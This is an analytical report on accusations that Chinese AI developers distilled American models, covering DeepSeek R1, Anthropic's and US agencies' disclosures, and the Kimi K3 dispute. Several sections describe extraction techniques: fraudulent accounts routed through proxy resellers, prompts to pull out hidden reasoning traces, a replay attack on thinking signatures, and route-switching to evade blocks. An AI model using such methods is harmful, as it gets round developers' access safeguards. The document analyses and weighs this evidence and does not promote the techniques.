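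*Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) contains the most specific information. Its anonymous sources said that in autumn 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people they believed might be linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. The timing fits, since DeepSeek was then preparing V3 and R1. But the sources did not identify the OpenAI model involved or show that DeepSeek trained on the data.

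DeepSeek disclosed details of its training data in response to referees at *Nature*, which published the R1 paper on 17 September 2025. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* describes R1 as probably the first major language model to go through peer review. DeepSeek said that V3-Base had learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books. It acknowledged that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3-Base might have learned from them indirectly, but said it had not included such text on purpose. DeepSeek also denied that R1 had learned by copying other models' reasoning examples, according to Particle.news' *Nature Publishes DeepSeek R1 Paper, Detailing $294,000 Training and H800 Cluster*.

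The researchers supported their denial with an experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which could not have learned from o1's traces because it was released in August 2024, a month before o1. After about 10,000 reinforcement learning updates, it solved 22% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 8% for the standard instruction-tuned version. On the 2025 problems, the scores were 18% and 5%.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reasoning without any text from o1. It is weaker evidence about R1, which had a far larger base model with more recent training data. It also does not rule out help from older OpenAI models, whose answers were already on the web before August 2024. Peer reviewers can judge whether a method is plausible and well described, but they do not normally audit a company's training data.

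### What the $5.6 million covers

R1's low cost attracted as much attention as its scores, but the famous figure of $5.6 million belongs to V3. DeepSeek calculated it from chip time:

| Stage of V3's training | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
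| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that its training cost figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and trial experiments. Because the figure is based on chip-hours, it also leaves out salaries and the cost of gathering data. R1's additional training took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000, again without the preliminary experiments.

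The figure is credible within those limits. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimated from general formulas that a model like V3 should need about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million reported. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar or lower performance, took 30.8 million, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). Most of this elevenfold difference comes from the models' design. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token, whereas Llama uses all 405 billion, eleven times as many.

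The confusion came from comparing the cost of one training run with much broader totals. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, sets V3's $5–6 million beside about $100 million for GPT-4o without establishing that the two figures cover the same expenses. Data Center Dynamics reported in *OpenAI claims DeepSeek used its model to train cheaper alternative* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that V3 was not as cheap as people thought and did not fundamentally change the economics of language models.

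The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) later raised a different objection in their joint advisory on distillation, calling the figure "misleading" because it omits the true cost of data obtained by distillation. Even if DeepSeek did buy such data, the purchase would probably add little to the total. The 800,000 examples used for R1 contain about 4.3 billion tokens, which would cost about $260,000 at an illustrative price of $60 per million. A copier would save more by avoiding research, but no published figure measures that saving.

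### Rediscovery or copying?

If the method was easy to rediscover, the most valuable thing DeepSeek got from OpenAI was the news that it worked. A developer that knows reinforcement learning will eventually work can keep funding it through disappointing early results, such as DeepSeek's failures with small models. DeepSeek also had most of what it needed. Its researchers had published their reinforcement learning algorithm in early 2024, before o1 appeared, and contest problems with known answers were freely available.

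R1-Zero is the best evidence for rediscovery. It reached 78% on the AIME before DeepSeek had made the starting set, and the model fine-tuned on that set did worse at first. If the paper is accurate, copied traces could not have been the main source of R1's mathematical ability.

OpenAI's decision to hide o1's reasoning traces also supports this reading. DeepSeek could buy o1's answers but not normally the reasoning behind them, and the answers would have added little where DeepSeek already had correct solutions. It might have got around the restriction and extracted some traces, and s1 shows that even a thousand can be useful. No evidence made public in 2025 showed that this happened, and the American agencies do not list o1 among the models that DeepSeek distilled. But hiding the traces also makes copying harder to detect, because outsiders can't compare R1's reasoning with o1's.

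The case that DeepSeek copied OpenAI's models is stronger for the abilities that R1 inherited from V3. DeepSeek acknowledges that V3-Base's training data contained OpenAI's answers, and that it also contained a large amount of step-by-step reasoning, which helped V3-Base produce the plausible attempts that reinforcement learning needs. DeepSeek's statement about OpenAI's text concerns pretraining, whereas a company that bought answers through an API would be more likely to use them in fine-tuning. The data that Microsoft's researchers reportedly saw leaving OpenAI could have improved V3's writing, instruction-following or general knowledge without teaching R1 to reason.

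On the public evidence, DeepSeek probably worked out for itself how to train a reasoning model, starting from a base model trained on an unknown amount of OpenAI's output. Hiding its models' reasoning traces did not protect OpenAI from a rival that could run its own reinforcement learning. Once DeepSeek released R1 with visible traces, developers without that ability could copy R1 instead, as Bespoke-32B's developers did.

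## Who has been accused of copying through paid access, and on what evidence?

When OpenAI complained about R1 in January 2025, it named one company and gave no figures. During 2026, American developers and security agencies accused eight Chinese companies by name of distilling American models, mostly through paid access. Anthropic published request counts for six of the eight. The accusers hold the logs behind these accusations, so outsiders have to judge the claims largely from summaries.

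### The disclosures of 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the House of Representatives' select committee on China. In extracts printed by The News, OpenAI wrote that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had got round its access restrictions by using third-party services that hid where requests came from, and that DeepSeek employees had developed code to automatically collect outputs for distillation. Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI had begun raising such concerns privately soon after R1 appeared, and now saw "new, obfuscated methods". *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a summary of the memo by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, gives no number of requests.

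Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), released the same day, described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning traces. The group inferred from the range of questions that the sender wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It said that Google's systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the traces. It named no company, and attributed such attempts to researchers and private companies around the world.

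Google's report does not attribute the extraction of Gemini's reasoning to China. But in written testimony to the same House committee in April, Mahmood, a co-author of work for the America First Policy Institute, cited the report when stating that Google, Anthropic and xAI had all accused Chinese companies of distillation attacks.

On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about four-fifths of the exchanges to MiniMax and less than 1% to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

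Anthropic also accused Alibaba of copying in a letter of 10 June to the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee. According to The Standard, Anthropic wrote that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had conducted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts.

In their joint advisory of 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, Zhipu's international brand. The agencies gave only rough volumes, such as billions of tokens and millions of exchanges for the six together, and billions of tokens for Z.AI alone. They were more specific about which American models each company had allegedly used. Two days later, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic accused seven companies, including Xiaomi and SenseTime, which the agencies had not named.

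| Accused company | Accuser and date | Period | Volume | Alleged target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | OpenAI, February | Since R1's release | Not reported | OpenAI's and other American models |
| None named | Google Threat Intelligence Group, February | Not given | Over 100,000 prompts | Gemini's reasoning |
| DeepSeek | Anthropic, February | Not given | Over 150,000 exchanges | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |
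| Moonshot | Anthropic, February | Not given | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Anthropic, February | Not given | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | Anthropic's letter, June | 22 April–5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | Claude |
| Alibaba | Anthropic, September | May–July 2026 | Over 151 million | Reasoning traces of Opus 4.6 and 4.7, software engineering |
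| Moonshot | Anthropic, September | May–July 2026 | Over 23 million | Reasoning traces, answers to its own customers |
| DeepSeek | Anthropic, September | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Reasoning traces, answers to its own customers |
| Zhipu | Anthropic, September | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning traces, grading, task writing |
| Xiaomi | Anthropic, September | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | New answers to its users' past conversations |
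| SenseTime | Anthropic, September | Not given | Not given | Claude transcripts bought from data vendors |
| MiniMax | Anthropic, September | Not given | Not given | Conversations passing through its own reseller |
| StepFun | NSA, CISA and FBI, September | Late 2025–early 2026 | Not given | Coding and tool use in Claude and GPT-5 models |

Opus is a class of large Claude models. Anthropic had not seen attempts to copy its restricted Mythos models. The advisory also lists Claude Fable 5 as a source for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

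### Which figures can be compared

The totals in the table are not directly comparable because they cover different lengths of time. Moonshot's total is nearly twice DeepSeek's, but it covers three months instead of two weeks. Per day, DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges and Moonshot about 250,000. Anthropic did not explain why it counted only two weeks for DeepSeek. If it chose an unusually busy period, DeepSeek's normal rate was lower.

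The two counts for Alibaba overlap from 1 May to 5 June, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter took place in May or later, subtracting them from the other count leaves about 122 million for the eight weeks after 5 June. That is about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day in the letter. Either Alibaba increased its traffic more than threefold after Anthropic complained to the Senate, or Anthropic later attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. The first explanation fits Anthropic's report that traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

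The February figures don't include dates, so nobody can calculate a growth rate from February to September. DeepSeek's total rose from 150,000 to 12.1 million, but the increase could reflect better detection as well as heavier use.

The amount of training data in an exchange also varies, since an exchange may be a one-line answer or one step in a long coding session. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges to Zhipu over ten days in June, but reported that Zhipu used most of them to clean up material it had already collected. Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of the exchanges it passed on from its customers. The counts therefore measure how heavily a company used Claude, but are only a rough guide to how much it could train on. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence work, told Fox News that the gains were "substantial" but could not give a precise figure.

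### How Anthropic linked accounts to companies

Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China. Chinese developers reached it mainly through proxy services, resellers that pass requests through accounts that hide the real customer. Chinese users call these services "transfer stations". They open accounts under false identities, and some use stolen payment cards or access keys. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

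Attributing this traffic starts with working out which accounts serve the same customer. The accounts that Anthropic connected to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. No single account would have stood out, but separate customers would be unlikely to match in all these ways.

To identify the customers, Anthropic relied on network addresses and metadata, the technical information that accompanies a request. It used metadata to trace requests to specific researchers at DeepSeek, and found metadata that matched the public profiles of senior employees at Moonshot. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same customers behave the same way on their own systems.

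Anthropic's logs, if it has described them accurately, are good evidence that people at these companies used Claude despite the ban, but they do not establish that those people trained models on the answers. Many engineers use Claude to write code, and developers routinely test their rivals' models. A large test programme could account for some of the 150,000 exchanges in DeepSeek's February total, but could hardly explain MiniMax's 13 million.

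The content of the requests helps to distinguish training from testing. DeepSeek asked Claude for the reasoning behind finished answers and for inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and Communist Party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted those replies to teach its own models to avoid censored subjects. Both kinds of request produce training examples but would be little use for testing Claude. Alibaba added the same instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning in a form that was easy to collect.

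MiniMax's rapid switch to the new Claude model is weaker evidence of copying than it first appears, because an ordinary software company might also move to a better model on the day it came out. The switch does suggest that MiniMax had automated its requests and could redirect millions of them with little work, which would help a copier start on a new model soon after its release.

Some companies may have exposed their training methods by using Claude as a programmer. SenseTime had Claude write the software for its distillation pipeline, then start and monitor the training runs. Those requests would show directly how SenseTime intended to use the transcripts it bought. Alibaba used Claude to help build its reinforcement learning environments. Anthropic states that transcripts Alibaba collected helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but does not explain how it traced them to those models.

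The evidence about MiniMax's reseller is more circumstantial. Anthropic found that MiniMax had set up a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious connection to MiniMax. The service sold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to any Chinese models, including MiniMax's own. Anthropic concluded that MiniMax had probably created the service to collect conversations for training. But a reseller might offer only American models because customers in China cannot easily buy them elsewhere. The hidden ownership is suspicious, but Anthropic did not report finding conversations from the service in MiniMax's training data.

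### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in its attributions without publishing the logs, the matching metadata or an estimate of its error rate. It has legitimate reasons to withhold the logs and metadata, since the logs contain customers' private data and a full account of the detection methods would help copiers evade detection. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and in February it used the findings to argue for keeping export controls on chips. An independent auditor with access to the logs could test its conclusions, but none has reported doing so.

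Shared proxy services make errors in the counts more likely. After Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second group, in which some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic therefore has to work out who sent each batch of requests, rather than assign a whole account to one company. If it makes a mistake, traffic from another company or from unrelated customers could be counted as Alibaba's, DeepSeek's or Xiaomi's.

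Several companies have more than one accuser. OpenAI, Anthropic and the American agencies all accused DeepSeek. Anthropic and the agencies both accused Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba and Zhipu. Only the agencies accused StepFun, and only Anthropic accused Xiaomi and SenseTime. It is hard to judge how much the agencies' agreement adds, because they do not explain, in the pages of their advisory that name the companies, whether they relied on their own intelligence or on information from the American developers. If they relied on the developers, the advisory partly repeats the same evidence.

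### Customer requests passed to Claude

In September, Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of sending their own customers' requests to Claude and returning its answers as their own models' work. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore or Japan. DeepSeek identified requests from people using its models through outside coding tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and forwarded those of selected users.

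This would give a copier's customers better answers and give the copier real tasks paired with Claude's solutions. Good prompts are scarce, and customers supply them for free.

It also exposed customers' secrets to Anthropic, which then made some details public. Anthropic described an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company who gave Kimi internal code and working passwords from several firms. It also described an IT worker who was handling data from an agency of the Russian defence ministry and thought that DeepSeek was answering. The organisations might recognise themselves from these details, but none has publicly confirmed them.

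Anthropic could see the forwarded requests directly, but it could not so easily see what happened to its answers after they reached Moonshot's or DeepSeek's servers. It concluded that Xiaomi had only saved Claude's answers and had not shown them to users, so it evidently had some basis for telling the cases apart, but it did not describe that basis. It also wrote that Moonshot forwarded requests "silently", then acknowledged that it did not know whether Moonshot had told its customers.

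The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, pointed out that without knowing how many requests Kimi receives in total, nobody can tell whether 300,000 was a large or tiny share. 林 also distinguished the online service from the published weights. Someone who tests Kimi through Moonshot's website might unknowingly be testing Claude, whereas someone who downloads and runs the weights is certainly testing Kimi. Distillation may still have shaped those weights, but Claude cannot raise their scores by answering questions live.

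### The joint advisory's dating problem

The advisory gives unusual detail about which American models each company used, as Stan (2026) emphasised in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. This detail makes the agencies' account easier to test, and the part about DeepSeek contains an error.

The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Most of the 12 models came out after R1.

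| Model on the agencies' list | Released | Available before R1? | Available by mid-2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | Just |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No | No |
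| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

The other two entries are "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", neither of which is the exact name of an OpenAI product. They may refer to the small versions of GPT-4.1 from April 2025, or "GPT-4 Mini" may refer to GPT-4o mini from 2024.

The agencies may have meant "R1" and "V3" to include later versions. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 at the end of May, and it kept the V3 name for further releases that year. FDD mentions that some developers suspected the updated R1 had learned from Gemini, which would fit the Gemini 2.5 entries. But the agencies' dates still don't fit their list. DeepSeek could not have distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, because Anthropic did not release it until late September. Either the list includes models distilled in a later campaign or the period is too short.

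The agencies may still be right that DeepSeek distilled all these models at some point. But the list cannot support the claim that these models helped to create the original R1, which caused the alarm in January 2025. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were certainly available in time, and neither was a reasoning model. The skills the agencies say DeepSeek extracted are also mostly unrelated to R1's strengths. They include legal work, professional writing and answering questions, but not mathematics or competitive programming.

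In their list for Moonshot, the agencies mixed permitted distillation with the unauthorised kind. They listed closed models such as GPT-5 beside GPT-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI gives away under a licence that allows people to modify and build on it. Training on GPT-oss-20b's outputs requires no false accounts and does not have to break any access rule.

The agencies' broadest conclusion is that distillation is the "core" of Chinese AI development rather than a supplement to it. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale shows how much a company wanted the outputs, but it doesn't measure how much they improved its models.

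### Replies from the companies and Beijing

The accused companies have mostly said nothing. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo, and Alibaba did not immediately respond about Anthropic's June letter. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered Fox News when it reported the February accusations. 林 reports that in September Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and DeepSeek did not answer an inquiry made outside office hours.

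DeepSeek's 2025 reply to the referees at *Nature* remains the most detailed defence from any of the accused companies. It covered the original R1, so it does not address the charges about July 2026. A company facing possible sanctions has reason to say little, so silence is not an admission. But Moonshot and DeepSeek could easily deny forwarding customers' requests if they had not done it, and these reports contain no such denial.

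The Chinese government was more direct, and in July it rejected the Trump administration's accusation that Moonshot had distilled American models to build Kimi K3. The News International reported in *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026) that China credited its AI sector's progress to independent work. The Commerce Ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but also argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to a summary by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*.

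The second argument, that the practice is common, might excuse copying but cannot show that it did not happen, so it matters most if the first argument is false. It also does not address whether the copying was authorised. Klein told Bloomberg that Anthropic uses distillation to improve its own models, but objected to rivals doing so without authorisation. After the joint advisory in September, the Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless and accused the United States of trying to monopolise the AI industry. It did not address the dates in the agencies' list, though doing so would have made a stronger objection.

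### Copying among companies of the same country

The clearest admission of distillation comes from an American company, xAI. Elon Musk testified in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models "to some extent". This is stronger evidence than an accusation because Musk was speaking under oath and against xAI's interest. But the phrase could describe a small experiment or a large part of xAI's training data, and it doesn't specify which models xAI used. Musk also said that AI companies generally distil each other's models, but this is not direct evidence against any other company.

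xAI is also among the alleged victims. The agencies listed Grok 4 as a source for DeepSeek and Grok Code Fast-1 as a source for Moonshot. A company can object to others copying its models after copying someone else's, but the overlap makes it difficult to present distillation as something that only Chinese companies do. The scale may still differ greatly. No American developer has published a count of exchanges for xAI to set beside those for the Chinese companies.

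The evidence was different in a case involving two Chinese companies, Huawei and Alibaba. In July 2025, an entity calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper about Huawei's language model Pangu Pro MoE. According to Dunya News' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, the paper found an "extraordinary correlation" between Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B, and suggested that Huawei had derived its model from Alibaba's. A day later, in a statement quoted in The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied that it had built Pangu by further training another manufacturer's model, and said Pangu was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips.

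HonestAGI accused Huawei of reusing open weights, which did not involve paid access or distillation. Alibaba had released Qwen 2.5 14B under a licence that allows others to modify it, so if HonestAGI was right, Huawei's offence would have been to present Alibaba's work as its own. The correlation alone does not prove that, because two models can resemble each other when their developers chose similar designs and training methods. The comparison needs a baseline from models known to be unrelated. Other researchers could make that comparison because both companies had published their weights, whereas nobody outside Anthropic can check its attribution of 151 million exchanges to Alibaba.

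## Was Kimi K3 built from Claude Fable 5?

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, 37 days after Anthropic first released Claude Fable 5, its most capable model open to the general public. Six days after the launch, the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build K3. Most accusations of 2026 concern months of traffic to many models, but this one concerns only Fable and K3, so outsiders can test it against the dates.

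### How close K3 came to the frontier

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, more than any earlier open-weight model, and uses 104 billion of them for each token. Moonshot first offered it through its own apps and API. The company published the weights and a technical report on 27 July, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

K3 trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, as Moonshot AI acknowledged in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026). The table's combined index comes from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as quoted in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. The other scores come from K3's model card.

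| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (many tests combined) | 57.1 | 59.9 | 58.9 | 55.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 | 91.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools (expert questions) | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | 49.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 84.6 |
| FrontierSWE (software engineering) | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 | 66.7 |
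| GDPval-AA v2 (office work, rating) | 1,686 | 1,747 | 1,736 | 1,593 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 | 55.7 |

K3 outscored Opus 4.8 on 43 of the 45 tests in the model card. Moonshot chose those tests, and some of Fable's scores are probably too low because the weaker Opus 4.8 answers requests that Fable's safeguards flag as risky. This happened on 35% of the tasks in one coding test. But K3 also did well on Arena, a site where ordinary users vote on rival models' answers. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that K3 ranked above Fable there for front-end coding and tied with GPT-5.6 Sol for text.

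### What the US government alleged

Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, made the accusation on X on 22 July. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation that let it switch quickly between ways of accessing American models to avoid detection. He also alleged that Moonshot trained its models on servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips, some newly acquired and some used through Thailand.

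Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, noted that Kratsios did not explain how the government had learned this. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, noted that he offered no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3.

The NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the charge in their September advisory, writing that Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3. They gave no quantity or dates, but they described software that Chinese companies used to switch routes automatically when an American developer blocked one, which matches the platform Kratsios described. Both statements come from the same government, which has not published the evidence behind either.

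If the allegation about chips is true, copying is a less complete explanation for K3, because a company with more computing power than outsiders assumed could have done more of its own training.

### Do the dates fit?

Moonshot did not answer Johnson's request for comment. The day after the accusation, Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied on X that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked, "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS." Shen (2026) quotes the reply in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*.

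Xian left out Fable's first release. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Fable on 9 June and withdrew it for all users three days later, when the US government imposed export controls on it. Xian's date for K3 is also a day early. SemiAnalysis found that Moonshot's blog and its post on X both give 16 July.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Time from K3's launch |
|---|---|---|
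| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 | 37 days before |
| 12 June | Anthropic withdraws Fable | 34 days before |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable | 15 days before |
| 9 July | Date of the task set in one of K3's published tests | 7 days before |
| 16 July | Moonshot launches K3 | – |
| 22 July | Kratsios accuses Moonshot | 6 days after |
| 27 July | Moonshot publishes K3's weights and technical report | 11 days after |
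| 8 September | The NSA, CISA and FBI publish their advisory | 54 days after |
| 10 September | Anthropic publishes its report on misuse | 56 days after |

Fable was therefore available for about 18 days before K3's launch, in two periods. Moonshot has not said when it trained K3, but the company almost certainly finished pretraining before July and probably before 9 June. Pretraining is the longest stage, and took 47 of the 56 days spent training the much smaller Olmo 3. Moonshot also wrote that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work optimising the low-level programs that run on the company's chips. A model that could do this had already completed most of its training.

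Xian's joke therefore refutes the idea that Moonshot trained all of K3 on Fable's outputs, but Kratsios's claim does not depend on that idea. A company can add a teacher model's answers in post-training, months after pretraining began.

Diogenes, in *Kimi K3*, a set of study notes on Moonshot's 47-page technical report, gives the order of K3's post-training:

1. Moonshot fine-tuned the base model on example answers.
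2. It used reinforcement learning to train nine specialist models, which differed in subject and in how long they reasoned.
3. It distilled the nine specialists into one model.

If Moonshot used Fable's answers in the first step, it then had to complete the other two steps before launch. It had about five weeks to do so if it collected the answers between 9 and 12 June, which seems feasible. It had at most 15 days, including testing, if it collected them in July, which would have been very tight. Moonshot could still have used Fable in July to grade attempts or write tasks for reinforcement learning, since it could add those while training was under way.

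Three days in June was long enough to collect a useful amount of data. At Moonshot's average rate of traffic to Claude over the summer, as counted by Anthropic, it would have collected about 750,000 exchanges, close to the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. Moonshot would have had to redirect its traffic to Fable almost immediately, as MiniMax reportedly did when an earlier Claude model came out. The dates therefore rule out Fable as the source of most of K3's training, but Moonshot could have used it late in the process.

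### Lambert's objection

In the days before Kratsios's accusation, the post-training researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in the Interconnects essay *Kimi K3* that if unauthorised distillation contributed to K3, it did so only to a "relatively small degree". He argued that K3 is too good to be a copy, and that Moonshot is solving the same engineering problems as OpenAI and Anthropic. The essay does not discuss when Fable was available.

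K3's quality is weak evidence of where it came from, because a model distilled from an excellent teacher would also score well. Lambert points out in the same essay that a distilled model can even outperform its teacher. K3's engineering is better evidence. Lambert had met members of the Kimi team in China and admired their culture. Those meetings gave him some first-hand knowledge, but they were not an audit of the team's training data.

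Other researchers Shen quotes called the accusation "political" and "reckless", and argued that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Their objection is to calling distillation theft, and it doesn't settle whether Moonshot trained K3 on Fable.

### Fable or Opus?

Anthropic's September report does not support the government's claim about Fable, even though Anthropic was the alleged victim and had the logs. Anthropic wrote that it saw Moonshot forward almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude, the vast majority of them to Opus models. It described all the campaigns it had traced since February as aimed at Opus-class models, and said Fable had featured in only one distillation case. It did not name that case, but the only company it described as targeting Fable was Zhipu, which gave up because of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards.

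The report does contain strong evidence that Moonshot wanted to train on Claude's reasoning. Claude's API normally withholds the full reasoning trace and instead returns a "thinking signature", which Anthropic's servers can later use to look up the trace. Moonshot saved these signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into full traces. Anthropic calls this a cross-session replay attack. It wrote that Moonshot built a pipeline to extract traces this way from its customers' forwarded requests and train its models on the traces. Those requests went mostly to Opus, so the traces came mostly from Opus.

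The agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled also differs from Anthropic's account in that it includes Opus 4.1, from August 2025, and Fable 5, but none of the Opus models released between them. Anthropic found other Chinese companies distilling Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 in the summer of 2026, so Moonshot probably used some of those too. The agencies and Anthropic may therefore have relied on different evidence.

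The two accounts could differ for several reasons. Moonshot may have accessed Fable through cloud providers and resellers whose customers Anthropic could not identify, or bought transcripts from people who had used it. The agencies might know of this from their own intelligence. Or the agencies may have made a mistake, as they did when they listed models released after R1 among R1's sources.

They may also have mistaken attempts to use Fable for successful use. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, requests that Fable's safeguards flag as distillation may go to Opus 4.8 instead, with a notice to the user. A copier who asked Fable for its reasoning could have received Opus's answers.

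Testing could account for some of Moonshot's use of Fable. Moonshot's model card includes Fable's results on Kimi Code Bench, an in-house test. According to the launch post, a third party ran Fable on another set of tasks. Moonshot, or someone working with it, had therefore obtained Fable's answers to long coding tasks, although Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. These comparisons do not show that Moonshot used the answers for training.

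K3 could have surpassed Opus 4.8 without learning from a stronger model such as Fable, because a company can use Opus's answers as a starting point and then improve its own model through reinforcement learning.

### What Moonshot developed itself

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), attributes much of the model's improvement to its design. Moonshot estimates that the new design, together with better data and training methods, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning computing power into ability.

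One change is to attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier parts of a text. Standard attention compares each new token with every earlier one, which takes a lot of computation in a long text. In 69 of its 93 layers, K3 instead uses Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size. Another change, Attention Residuals, lets each layer draw selectively on the results of earlier layers, whereas a standard model adds them all together. K3 also divides much of its network into 896 "experts" and sends each token to only 16 of them.

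Moonshot could not have learned these designs from Claude's answers, because a model's text does not reveal its architecture. Lambert traces Kimi Delta Attention to Moonshot's earlier Kimi Linear paper and to academic work from late 2024. Moonshot also published the code for the new attention method and for the isolated virtual machines in which K3 practised tasks during reinforcement learning. Moonshot used 51 million of these machines, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, so K3's own practice was a large part of its training.

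The final stage of post-training is also evidence of Moonshot's own work. It used on-policy distillation, which requires token probabilities that Moonshot had for its nine specialist models but could not get from Claude. The specialists could still have learned from Claude's answers during fine-tuning. An original architecture makes training more efficient, but its developer could still train on text from a rival's model.

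### Can K3's behaviour identify its teacher?

A Chinese model's claim to be Claude is weak evidence of distillation, though some people treat it as proof. Models can pick up the name in several other ways. The web contains many conversations with Claude, and a model can learn from them in pretraining, as DeepSeek says V3-Base did from OpenAI's answers. A coding tool's instructions may also identify whatever model it runs as Claude. MiniMax reportedly did the reverse, inserting instructions meant to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product. In Kimi's case, the answer may have come from Claude itself, unless the tester ran the downloaded weights.

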